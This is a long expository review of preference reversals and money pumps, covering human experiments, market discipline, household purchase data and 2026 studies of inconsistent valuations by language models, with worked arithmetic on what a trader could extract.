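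A money pump takes money from people for giving two answers that disagree, not for being wrong about what they want. The random-offer method, by contrast, penalizes a price that differs from what the bet is worth to the subject, even if only by a cent or so. In Chu and Chu's experiment, where nobody played a bet, a subject could have avoided any loss by tossing a coin to pick a favorite and pricing it a dollar above the other bet. Braga points out that the subjects' preferences over the bets did not affect what they earned, and that the experiment gave them no experience of the bets from which to learn those preferences.

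In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017) theorize that people learn their preferences through experience. They distinguish learning one's own tastes from learning how an institution works, and argue that choices can become consistent without matching the underlying preferences. Chu and Chu's subjects certainly learned how the institution worked.

The case for discovery is better in the later experiments because of how people corrected themselves. A subject who has chosen the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5 can escape the pump in three ways: by lowering the price of the $-bet to $3 or less, by raising the price of the P-bet to at least $5, or by choosing the $-bet instead. Someone who only wanted to stop the losses might do any of these, but people mostly lowered the price of the $-bet. The choices in the 1990 study suggest that this price had been too high,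 so lowering it brought people's prices closer to what they would choose.

This isn't conclusive, because a subject who had merely become cautious might do the same. Subjects see themselves pay out money when they buy the $-bet at the high price they named, and they could easily learn from this never to name a high price. That rule would also explain why they gave lower values to other gambles with long odds. One test would be to compare a subject's new price with the amount at which they switch from the bet to cash when choosing directly between the two. A subject who has worked out what the bet is worth to them should name a price near that amount, while one who is only being cautious may name a much lower price.

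People can also become consistent without losing money to anyone. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, let subjects watch plays of the lotteries before making any decisions, and the reversals went away. Watching a gamble with long odds lose repeatedly teaches people something about the gamble, which Chu and Chu's trades did not do. But it may also give people a new aim rather than reveal a taste they already had. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz found that playing out the gambles made answers more consistent even without payment, and suggested that the outcomes let subjects "keep score", which may be a new aim of this kind.

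Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts Daniel Kahneman's more general objection to Plott's hypothesis, which is that Plott never gives up the assumption of rationality. Plott treats consistent behavior as people's normal state and assumes that when they behave inconsistently, their rationality is latent. Kahneman thought that consistent behavior needs a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent behavior does, and for subjects who have just lost money, fear of losing more is an obvious candidate. Sugden and three colleagues also tested the hypothesis directly and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted after people had repeated a task with real incentives, although on Plott's account they should have faded.

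Kahneman thought that people sometimes recognize one of their conflicting answers as the truer one. In emails to Sugden, he described an informal study in which people considered whether they would replace a lost ticket and whether they would buy a ticket after losing money. Those who first said they wouldn't replace a lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost money. Those who took the questions in the opposite order stayed with their decision to buy. In other problems, people who saw their two answers side by side had no idea which to keep, as happened to the student in the 1971 interview.

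A trader stops making money whether a subject has discovered a preference or adopted a safe rule. The difference matters to anyone using the answers to learn what the subject values, because a subject who tosses a coin is perfectly consistent but reveals nothing about their values.

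## Why ordinary markets seldom punish inconsistent people

In the arbitrage experiments, experimenters compared each subject's choices with the prices they set and charged them for every mismatch. Shops don't do this. Customers in ordinary markets trade one thing at a time for money, and they learn only the price and whether they bought. Economists have had people trade gambles in repeated auctions, without running a money pump on them, to test whether this kind of experience makes people consistent.

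### Five rounds of selling a bet

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, put subjects in groups of five and gave each subject the same bet to sell. Whoever named the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. Because sellers' own prices never determined what they were paid, subjects had nothing to gain by asking for more than the bet was worth to them. Each group repeated the auction five times for each of two bets, and then every subject chose between the two.

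Braga reports that, among subjects whose earnings depended on their decisions, first-round prices contradicted 75 percent of the choices of the P-bet but only 8 percent of the choices of the $-bet. By the fifth round, the rates were 28 and 33 percent. Reversals had become less frequent overall and about equally common in both directions, as one would expect from random slips. Other subjects priced the bets five times on their own, against random offers, and still showed the usual one-sided pattern at the end, although this group made only 20 choices. Plott used the auction results to illustrate his view that people discover consistent preferences through experience.

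But the prices could also have changed without anyone discovering anything. Shaping is people's tendency to move their own prices toward earlier market prices, even when those prices give them no information about what the item is worth to them. Suppose five people ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £8 for the $-bet. The market price is the second-lowest, £4. If everyone then moves halfway toward it, the middle price falls from £5 to £4.50. Asking prices for a P-bet are closer together, say from £2.75 to £3.75 in steps of 25p, so the same adjustment lowers the middle price by only 12.5p. Reversals become rarer simply because the auction rule sets a low market price and everyone moves toward it.

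Loomes and colleagues cite an experiment with coffee mugs in which the way bids and asking prices changed depended on the rule for setting the market price. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price in groups of ten, buyers raised their bids over time and sellers lowered their asking prices. The reverse happened when the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it. Subjects in Cox and Grether's auctions also asked for more when earlier market prices had been higher.

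### An auction without the bias

To remove this bias, Loomes and colleagues used the median bid or asking price as the market price. People might still move their bids or asking prices toward it, but that would not change the median.

They recruited 175 students at the University of East Anglia and divided them into 33 trading groups of five or seven. The $-bet was a 19 percent chance of £18, worth £3.42 on average, and the P-bet was an 81 percent chance of £4, worth £3.24. Each group took part in a buying auction and a selling auction for each bet, and each auction had six rounds. Buyers started with £9 in cash and sellers with the bet. A computer asked buyers whether they would pay £9, then lowered the amount in steps until they agreed. It asked sellers whether they would accept £9, then lowered the amount in the same steps until they refused, so nobody had to name a price. After each round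 the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose between the two bets, and one randomly drawn decision counted for real money.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, $-bet | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average selling price minus buying price, P-bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Usual and opposite reversals, selling prices | 49 and 10 | 42 and 19 |
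| Usual and opposite reversals, buying prices | 39 and 10 | 41 and 12 |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, mostly because sellers asked less for the $-bet. Among the traders whose bids and asking prices set the market price, the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011) reports a field experiment in which the experimenter gave traders market experience they hadn't sought out, and that experience alone was enough to eliminate an anomaly of this kind.

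Preference reversals hardly changed. With selling prices, they became somewhat less one-sided, but their total number rose slightly. With buying prices, there was no improvement.

The students had named buying and selling prices for both bets. Subtracting their selling price for the P-bet from their buying price for the $-bet gives a rough estimate of the most a money pump could make per round. This averaged 44p in the first round and 46p in the sixth, so practice in the market did not reduce it. But these averages include the 99 students who chose the $-bet, who could price it higher without being inconsistent. The margin may well have been smaller among the 76 who chose the P-bet.

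### Only costly mistakes get corrected

Loomes and colleagues wanted to test "market discipline", their name for one account of how people might learn consistency from markets. On this account, people have consistent underlying preferences but make mistakes in expressing them, and they correct the mistakes that have left them worse off.

Most mistakes in an auction cost nothing. Suppose five people bid £6, £5, £3.50, £3 and £2 for a bet, and the two highest bidders buy at the median price of £3.50.

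- The person who bid £6 thinks the bet is really worth £4. They bid too much but still got a bargain, so they have no reason to change.
- The person who bid £5 thinks it is worth £3. They have overpaid by 50p and will bid less next time.
- The person who bid £3 thinks it is worth £2. They also bid too much, but they didn't buy and will never notice.
- The person who bid £2 thinks it is worth £4. They have missed a bargain and will bid more.

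Repetition should therefore correct the mistakes of people whose bids put them on the wrong side of the market price, but leave many other mistakes uncorrected. After enough rounds, the price should reflect the true preferences of the people whose bids set it, even if other people's bids remain very inaccurate.

The results for buying and selling prices fit this account well, but those for preference reversals don't. If market discipline had been working, students whose asking prices were close to the market price should have become especially consistent. In the sixth round, 58 students asked for amounts within 50p of the market price for both bets. Seventeen of them still showed the usual reversal and five showed the opposite one, about the same proportions as in the whole group.

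Loomes and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Some of the gap between buying and selling prices comes from a habit of haggling, in which people bid low and ask high. In these auctions the habit only loses them good trades, and a few rounds can teach them that. But a person can understand the auction and still overvalue the $-bet, by starting from its £18 prize and adjusting too little for the odds. Each auction trades one bet for money, so nobody has to swap one bet for the other at the prices they have named. A student can therefore overvalue the $-bet relative to the P-bet through all 24 rounds without making a trade that exposes the conflict.

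The students also had no chance to learn from the bets, because nobody played them until the end of the session. In Cox and Grether's auctions, four people out of five played the bet in every round, and those who played a $-bet usually lost. Braga suspected that these losses had lowered the prices. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) tested this explanation against shaping. It found little sign that people followed earlier prices and strong evidence that they bid less after bad outcomes. Moderate experience eliminated the usual reversal, but further experience produced the opposite one.

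That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are discovering what the bets are worth to them. They seem to keep lowering their price for the bet that has disappointed them, and their prices match their choices only temporarily as that price falls. Someone who then chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher may be vulnerable to a money pump in the opposite direction.

### How much shoppers could lose on paper

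Outside the laboratory, researchers can look for inconsistency in what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of groceries when another would have cost less, the shopper presumably prefers the first. If the same shopper buys the second basket in another month, when the first would have cost less, the two purchases conflict. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) calculate how much money such conflicts involve in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*.

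Suppose coffee costs $6 and tea $4 in March, and a shopper buys six packets of coffee and four of tea for $52. In April the prices are the other way round, and the shopper buys four packets of coffee and six of tea, again for $52. Each month the other month's basket would have cost only $48. A trader who could buy each basket for $48 and sell it to the shopper for $52 would make $8. The money pump index divides this by the shopper's total spending, $104, which gives 7.7 percent. If the shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x*′ at prices *p*′, and *p*·*x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*, then

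MPI = [*p*·(*x* − *x*′) + *p*′·(*x*′ − *x*)] / (*p*·*x* + *p*′·*x*′).

For a longer cycle, the index adds up the differences around the whole loop in the same way.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of checkout records from 494 households in a Midwestern city, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once. The average index was about 6 percent, or $12.80 on a typical month's food bill of $213. The average household had only three conflicting pairs of months out of a possible 325, so the $12.80 isn't a monthly loss. Poorer households and smaller ones tended to have a higher index.

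Even these sums may not reflect real inconsistency. The records contain shelf prices, but some customers used coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors as large as the coupon discounts, none of the conflicts was large enough to rule out consistent preferences. Their test is lenient by design, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistent preferences in only about 5 percent of cases. Nor did anyone collect the money. The trader would need to buy at the other month's prices and sell at this month's, and Echenique and colleagues describe this trader as fictional.

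List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, used the same standard of consistency to test whether trading makes people more consistent. At a shopping mall, they had children and teenagers choose between bundles of juice and chips. Of those who traded sports cards, 66 percent chose consistently, compared with 34 percent of the rest. Consistent children might be more interested in trading to begin with, so List and Millimet gave some of the non-traders $25 worth of cards to get them started. Seven months later, these children averaged 2.85 violations of the standard and those not given cards averaged 3.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. List and Millimet still conclude that trading experience helps, because violations fell by about two among all those who traded and hardly at all among those who didn't.

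### Competition between traders

Competition between sellers usually protects a person who would pay too much for something. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. They buy it at the ordinary price, because any seller who asked for more would lose the sale to another. But if they believe that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them far more.

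Laibson also works through a money pump on a person who keeps changing their mind about when to consume. This person has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Each day they give later days half the weight of the present one, but they wrongly expect to treat the second and third days equally when the time comes. With *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ for the three days' food, they value a plan today at

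ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃).

A trader with no competitors offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units in exchange for the original 3, 2 and 1. The two plans are equally good by the formula, so the person accepts. The next day they care more about eating now, and the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46. They accept again and end up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than they started with.

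Competing traders would have to offer better terms, until they were exchanging food one for one. The person would then swap 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, change their mind the next day, and swap back to 3, 2 and 1. They would be as inconsistent as before but would have lost nothing. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive equilibrium, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. The result holds for a wide class of preferences over time, whatever people believe about their own future behavior.

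The proof doesn't cover preference reversals, but competition should limit them in much the same way. A trader can sell someone a $-bet for £5 only if that person doesn't know another trader is selling it for £3.50. Loomes and colleagues point out that a trader needs monopoly access to an individual to pump them.

Competition doesn't fully protect inconsistent people. In an example from Laibson, someone trades at fair prices and ends up with the same total amount of food, but on each of the three days they rate the new plan as worse than the one they started with. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that money pumps become plausible again when trading is costly and people misjudge how they will behave later.

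Buyers may also misjudge the product. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by asking one previous buyer how it went. If a ticket costs $9.50 and has a 90 percent chance of paying $10, the buyer loses 50 cents on average, but nine out of ten previous buyers will recommend it. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such people can be exploited over time through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value.

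Sellers in competitive markets also profit from the way they present a price. Laibson reports that in a set of 80 eBay auctions, sellers took in $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when they charged $3.99 for it. This framing effect cost buyers money without a series of trades. In another of Laibson's examples, a bank sells accounts below cost and makes up the difference with fees that some customers don't foresee. A rival that explained the fees would mostly teach customers to avoid them, and those customers would then have no reason to leave a bank that was giving them a cheap account.

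### Refusing to deal

Loomes and colleagues doubt that having consistent preferences protects people from money pumps. They write that transparent money pumps occur in everyday life mostly in confidence tricks, which people probably avoid through simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email.

This explanation is plausible, though its proponents have no data on it. Ignoring a stranger's offer stops a money pump before the first trade, even for people who don't know which of their preferences conflict. The student in the 1971 interview noticed the problem only after two trades. The habit makes people miss some good offers, but that is probably a smaller loss than the effort of checking all their preferences against one another. An AI agent whose job is to respond to incoming offers can't protect itself this way.

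It is harder to say how much the habit protects people. If competition keeps prices down and the possible profit is a few pence a round, few traders will try to pump anyone, and people who never refuse an offer may be just as safe. Shops also post their prices instead of asking customers what they would pay, so overvaluing an item often doesn't change what a customer pays. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make the same losing offers to people with and without the habit, and leave both groups free to refuse.

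The habit helps people only when the trader approaches them. The eBay bidders and the customers who opened an account with the bank had gone looking for something to buy.

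## Language models that choose one gamble and price the other higher

Language models give inconsistent answers about gambles, much as the students did in 1971. In a preregistered experiment in 2026, a researcher gave 28 pairs of bets, each with a P-bet and a $-bet, to four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For each pair, the researcher asked which bet the model preferred and what it would sell each bet for. Each question was a separate, stateless call, so the model had no record of its choice when it named a price.

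Each question came in three formats. The primary format gave the odds as decimals, another gave them as fractions, and the last described the choice in terms of bets the model already owned. The researcher used each provider's lowest and highest reasoning settings, which control how much a model works on a problem before answering. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, served as a check. The experiment took 25,920 calls (36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 formats × 2 settings × 10 repetitions × 4 models).

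These are the averages for the 28 pairs in the primary format:

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound on inconsistency | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The first experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same lopsided pattern, with corresponding shares of 42.5 and 3.1 percent. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight check pairs, so they could compare gambles, but they had trouble when one bet offered better odds and the other a bigger prize.

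All four models were more consistent at the highest setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Answers at that setting were about ten times as long on average, but Gemini improved without writing longer answers, so length can't be the whole explanation. Technical faults probably didn't cause the reversals, since the models never refused outright and only nine answers were unreadable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them.

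### How to score a contradiction between separate calls

No single call contained both a choice and a price, so the researcher had to compare shares of answers. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in eight calls out of ten. When its prices for the two bets are compared, the $-bet has the higher price 60 percent of the time and the P-bet 30 percent, and the remaining 10 percent are ties. Call the share of P-bet choices *p* and the share of comparisons in which the P-bet has the higher price *v*, with ties split evenly. Here *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.35. If someone picks a choice and a pair of prices at random, the probability that they disagree is

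*p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*v* = 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

The 0.52 is the usual reversal and the 0.07 is the opposite one.

Random matching can overstate a model's inconsistency. A model that is torn between two bets, favoring each half the time in both tasks, scores 0.5. The lower bound therefore matches choices with price comparisons so that as many as possible agree. When 80 of 100 choices and 35 of 100 price comparisons favor the P-bet, all 35 comparisons can be matched with P-bet choices, and the 20 choices of the $-bet can be matched with comparisons that also favor the $-bet. In the remaining 45 pairs, the model chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher, so the bound is |*p* − *v*|, or 0.45.

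The difference between the total and the bound measures how much of the disagreement comes from scattered answers. In the table, it falls from 14.2 points at the lowest reasoning settings to 3.6 at the highest. So of the 17.7 points that the models gained at the higher settings, 10.6 came from less scattered answers and only 7.1 from closer agreement between choices and prices.

### Ties, noise and position

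The treatment of ties makes these rates hard to interpret. A model that always chooses the P-bet and always gives both bets the same price has *v* = 0.5. Its inconsistency and its lower bound are both 50 percent, with all of the inconsistency in the usual direction. Yet its choices don't contradict its prices, because anyone who values two bets equally can pick either. Ties could be common, because the researcher counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties and some of the pairs had nearly equal average payoffs.

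Suppose, more generally, that a model prices bets by their average payoff but takes the safer bet when it has to choose. It will be inconsistent on 100 percent of pairs where the $-bet pays clearly more on average, 50 percent where the averages are about equal, and zero where the P-bet pays more. This model would produce a strong one-sided pattern without overpricing any bet. The researcher's illustration fits this description. A small business has one sales lead with an 80 percent chance of a $300 job and another with a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the first but puts a higher price on the second. The leads are worth $240 and $280 on average, so the higher price is reasonable. If the models were doing this, their inconsistency should vary sharply with which bet had the higher average payoff.

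Noise is easier to deal with in experiments with language models than in experiments on people. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if someone has a stable preference, and errors in each task are as likely to go one way as the other, then *p* and *v* must fall on the same side of one half, though they can differ. When *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.55, the lower bound is 0.25, but a stable preference for the P-bet would give the same result if pricing were noisier than choosing. If *v* were 0.35 instead, a stable preference could not explain the result.

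Researchers can almost never apply this test to one person, because nobody will answer the same question often enough, but a language model will answer it ten thousand times. The number of pairs on which *p* and *v* fall on opposite sides of one half would be better evidence of real reversals than the average bound. Ten calls are too few for close cases, because a model that would choose the P-bet 60 percent of the time in the long run has about a one in six chance of choosing it four times or fewer. In their audit, Ford and colleagues count a reversal only if the confidence intervals of the two estimates exclude zero in opposite directions, which is suitably strict.

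The order of the bets could also affect the choices. Each bet came first equally often, which balances a preference for the first position but does not remove it. A model that always picked the first bet would have *p* = 0.5 and score 50 percent whatever its prices were. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) documents answers fixed by position in this way. In a test on one model, a higher effort setting made the model reason more often but did not make its answers depend less on position. The good results on the check pairs suggest that the four models weren't simply picking by position, but position might still decide a choice between two bets that a model finds about equally attractive.

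### What a trader could take

Nobody offered the models a trade, and all the prices were selling prices. A money pump works only on a model that would pay more for the $-bet than it would accept for the P-bet, and selling prices alone can't show whether a model would do so.

Suppose a model prefers an 80 percent chance of $7.50 to a 20 percent chance of $30, but would sell the $7.50 bet for $6 and the $30 bet for $8. Both bets pay $6 on average. A trader running the usual pump would make $2 a round if the model would also pay $8 for the $30 bet, but would lose 50 cents a round if it would pay only $5.50. The inconsistency rate would be the same in both cases, and it would also be the same whether the model's two selling prices were 30 cents or $10 apart.

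A trader could make little money from the model that prices bets at their average payoff and chooses the safer one. Even if the model bought and sold at the same prices, the trader could gain at most the difference between the two bets' average payoffs each round. These differences were modest in the experiment, and close to zero for some pairs.

The swap is uncertain too. A model that chooses the P-bet when it owns neither bet might not trade away a $-bet it already owns to get it. The format that described the choice in terms of ownership comes closest to testing this. But even if the model refused the swap, its principal could still lose money, because the trader has already sold for $8 a bet that pays $6 on average. A trader who sold hundreds of independent bets like this could skip the swap and rely on wins and losses to even out. The swap makes the profit certain, but most of the money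 comes from the overpriced sale, as it did in the 1971 interview.

If the model inflates only its selling prices, the small business would just miss chances to sell its second lead and might not notice.

A model's answers about gambles may also reveal little about its other decisions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers on lotteries with how they handle risk in dilemmas, using three versions of the prompt and three levels of reasoning. The lottery answers predicted the dilemma answers in almost none of the combinations. A model might reverse its preferences on every pair of bets and still be consistent about insurance, or the other way round.

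A trader might predict a model's choices better from its earlier deals than from its answers to a questionnaire. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated how much weight models give to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They made one set of estimates from 15 standard tests and another from the models' play in three games about shared resources. The test results did not consistently predict play, but estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others. The games involved no P-bets or $-bets, so this evidence is only suggestive.

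### Copying the textbook

Many textbooks describe preference reversals, and the models may have learned from these books how people answer such questions. A model that recognized the pair of bets could reproduce the human pattern without any tendency of its own to overprice bets with large prizes.

Language models can copy human biases. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, described a made-up experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them some other amount. In one version, most people refused to risk $5, and in another, most accepted. When the models then faced the same choices, they leaned the way the described participants had. The supposed number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made no significant difference.

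In another test, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains when it had nothing to read beforehand, and 1.79 times as heavily after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people. The prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, so it may partly have been following instructions.

The figure of 1.09 is evidence against the copying explanation. Loss aversion is at least as famous as preference reversal, and GPT-4o must have read about it many times in training. If that were enough to produce the bias, the model should have been strongly loss averse before it read anything in the experiment. The newer models in the preference reversal experiment may be better at recognizing a famous problem, but having read about it doesn't explain much alone.

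Copying also became less common when it cost more. Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies of equal value and told the models that people preferred one of them. The models then chose between a lottery that paid in either currency and a sure payment. The popular currency influenced the choice in 37.5 percent of sessions when the sure payment was worth as much as the lottery, and in 17 percent when it was worth half as much. If preference reversals are copied, they may likewise become rarer as the trader raises the stakes. Still, 17 percent is a large share when the choice gives up half the expected payoff.

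The researcher who ran the preference reversal experiment proposes testing for copying with gambles that don't look like the textbook ones. The bets could be presented as sales leads, for example, or have more than two outcomes each. Researchers could also ask models to value bets in chances of winning instead of dollars. When Shubatt and Yang did this with people, the usual reversal disappeared. If a model overprices $-bets because it starts from the dollar prize, its reversals should disappear too. A model that was only repeating the textbook pattern would have less reason to change its answers, since the version with probabilities is much less well known.

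### Are separate calls one agent?

In the 1971 interview, Lichtenstein could confront a student with two conflicting answers that the student had given. In the experiment on language models, the conflicting answers came from separate calls with no access to each other, and it isn't obvious that they belong to one agent. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat every session as a separate agent, comparable to one participant in a psychology experiment. On that view, the researcher compared the choices of one group of agents with the prices given by two other groups.

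Sessions that are each consistent can look inconsistent as a group in such a comparison. Suppose half the sessions would price the P-bet at $4 and the $-bet at $3, and the other half would price them at $6 and $5. Every session prefers the P-bet, so *p* = 1. But when the two prices come from different sessions, a quarter of the comparisons pair a $4 price for the P-bet with a $5 price for the $-bet. That makes *v* = 0.75, so the inconsistency and its lower bound are both 25 percent, although no session would contradict itself. The bound is therefore not a minimum for contradictions within a session.

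This effect can't explain a pair for which the model always chooses the P-bet and nearly always prices the $-bet higher. If the model prices the P-bet higher in every session, then the P-bet prices are higher as a group, and *v* can't fall below one half.

The question itself may affect which preferences a session has. A model might answer cautiously when asked to choose and more boldly when asked for a price, with each set of answers consistent on its own. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports the general idea that a model's answers reflect several rankings of the options instead of one. Such a model would have no single preference for the experiment to measure.

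Whether the calls trade from the same account matters more for the principal's money than whether they share a mind. A firm might have one clerk who buys bets and likely overpays for big prizes, and another who handles exchanges and always takes the safer bet. Each clerk may be consistent, but a trader can still sell the first a $-bet, swap it with the second for the P-bet and buy back the P-bet, leaving the firm with a loss. A business that sends each decision to a fresh call has set up its purchasing in the same way.

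Many AI agents keep a record of their past actions, so the next step is to test a model that makes the choice and names both prices in one session, with the order of the questions varied. Yechiam and Tarabeih found some sign that this would make models more consistent. When GPT-4o decided on all the coin tosses together instead of one after another, the human example swayed it only where the possible loss equaled the possible gain, so copying the example did not lower its expected payoff. If models also reconcile their choices and prices within a session, a trader would have to spread the trades over several sessions, which the firm that runs the agent may be able to prevent.

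## Language models whose valuations change with the menu or the question

Language models also give conflicting values for ordinary purchases, which involve no odds to misjudge. In July 2026, Ford and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

### Two ways to ask what a flight is worth

Each prompt described a user in a sentence or two, such as a traveler who says "Keeping the fare low is my main priority". In some prompts, the model saw one item without its price and had to state the most this user would pay for it. In others, it saw two items with their listed prices and had to state how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between them. A negative answer meant the second item had to become cheaper. Each model answered 60 questions of the first kind and 240 of the second, 15 times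 each, in stateless calls.

The answers are consistent if a single dollar value for each item explains all of them. Let *U*(*x*) and *U*(*y*) be the values of two items with listed prices *p* and *q*. The item answers should then be *U*(*x*) and *U*(*y*), and the answer to the exchange question should be

[*U*(*y*) − *q*] − [*U*(*x*) − *p*].

Suppose one flight is worth $400 to the user and costs $300, and another is worth $480 and costs $350. The first leaves the user $100 better off and the second $130, so the exchange answer should be $30. The test allows each item to have any value, so a model can't fail it merely by having unusual tastes. But it assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, and a user on a tight budget might reasonably violate that assumption.

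Ford and colleagues found the values that best fitted each model's average answers and measured how far the answers still missed them. They also made 48 direct comparisons between exchange answers and item answers:

| Model | Typical misfit, flights | Typical misfit, apartments | Typical misfit, hotels | Clear disagreements (of 48) | Clear reversals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
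| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The misfits are percentages of the average listed price. A disagreement is clear if chance is unlikely to explain it, and a reversal is clear if the two kinds of question favor opposite offers and noise almost certainly doesn't explain why.

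The hotel figures look much worse partly because of the design. For each user, the fit had only 3 hotel values to explain 23 answers, but 19 flight values to explain 38, and having more values makes any set of answers easier to fit. Hotels also did worse in the direct comparisons, which don't depend on the fit. The two answers differed by at least a quarter of the average price, even on a cautious estimate, in 17 to 75 percent of hotel comparisons, depending on the model. For flights and apartments, the share was never above 11 percent. The hotel offers included a half-star room at $1,000 a night. A model that starts from a listed price and adjusts too little would badly misjudge such an offer, but only in the exchange questions, because the item questions list no price. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

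The models' exchange answers also disagreed when they compared two items directly and then in two steps, but reversals were rare here, at most 4 in 96 comparisons. The disagreement grew when the researchers split a single change, such as a larger apartment or a shorter flight, into more steps. Across the six models, the average disagreement ranged from 0.5 to 8.3 percent of the price with two steps and from 10.5 to 36.2 percent with sixteen. The researchers tested only four changes this way. If the pattern holds more widely, a trader could sell an agent sixteen small upgrades and take them all back in one exchange, or do the opposite, depending on which route the agent prices higher.

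Ford and colleagues didn't try to repair the inconsistency, and repeating the calls doesn't remove it. They advise designers to choose a more consistent model and to check its answers against those of real people. But the number of clear disagreements is a poor measure of consistency. Qwen had the fewest, but its misfits were no smaller than the other models'. Its answers were probably noisier, which makes disagreements harder to detect. A designer could also ask only the item questions, store the values, and calculate every exchange price from them. The agent's prices would then agree with one another, whether or not they matched what the user wanted.

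### A losing round without a reversal

The agent that traded airline tickets earlier lost money because its answer to the exchange question was too small relative to its item prices. An answer that is too large also loses money. Suppose an agent says that item A is worth 300 to its user and item B is worth 250, but when asked about an exchange, it says the user would pay 80 to have A instead of B.

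1. The agent buys B for 250.
2. It pays 80 to exchange B for A.
3. It sells A for 300.

The model has paid 330 and received 300, so it loses 30, and the cycle can repeat. Its values for A and B differ by 50, and the trader collects the gap between 50 and 80. The direct comparisons measure exactly this gap, after accounting for listed prices.

The agent prefers A to B throughout, so this is not a reversal. A list of clear reversals would therefore miss most of the disagreements that a trader could use. Each model had between one and six clear reversals.

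As with the gambles, the trades assume that the agent buys and sells at the same price. If the user would not sell A for less than 340, the trader would lose 10 a round. Nobody asked the models for selling prices, so the hotel results, though large, don't show that a trader could make money this way.

A trader may also have to rely on a model's choices instead of stated amounts. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms at different prices and inferred the value of each feature from their choices. Larger models generally gave meaningful values, although details about the user could greatly raise or lower those values. Ford and colleagues did not compare stated amounts with choices, so a model that names 250 for B might still refuse B at 250, as people do with the $-bet.

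### Reading preferences from a model's scores

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, without using stated prices. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10 percent, and the other had an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. The models had to answer immediately with only A or B.

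To produce a letter, a language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. It then draws one at random, with higher scores more likely. If *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are the scores for the two letters, the odds of choosing A are

*P*(A) / *P*(B) = exp[(*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ) / *τ*],

where *τ*, the temperature, sets how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1 between the scores gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 4 gives 55 to 1.

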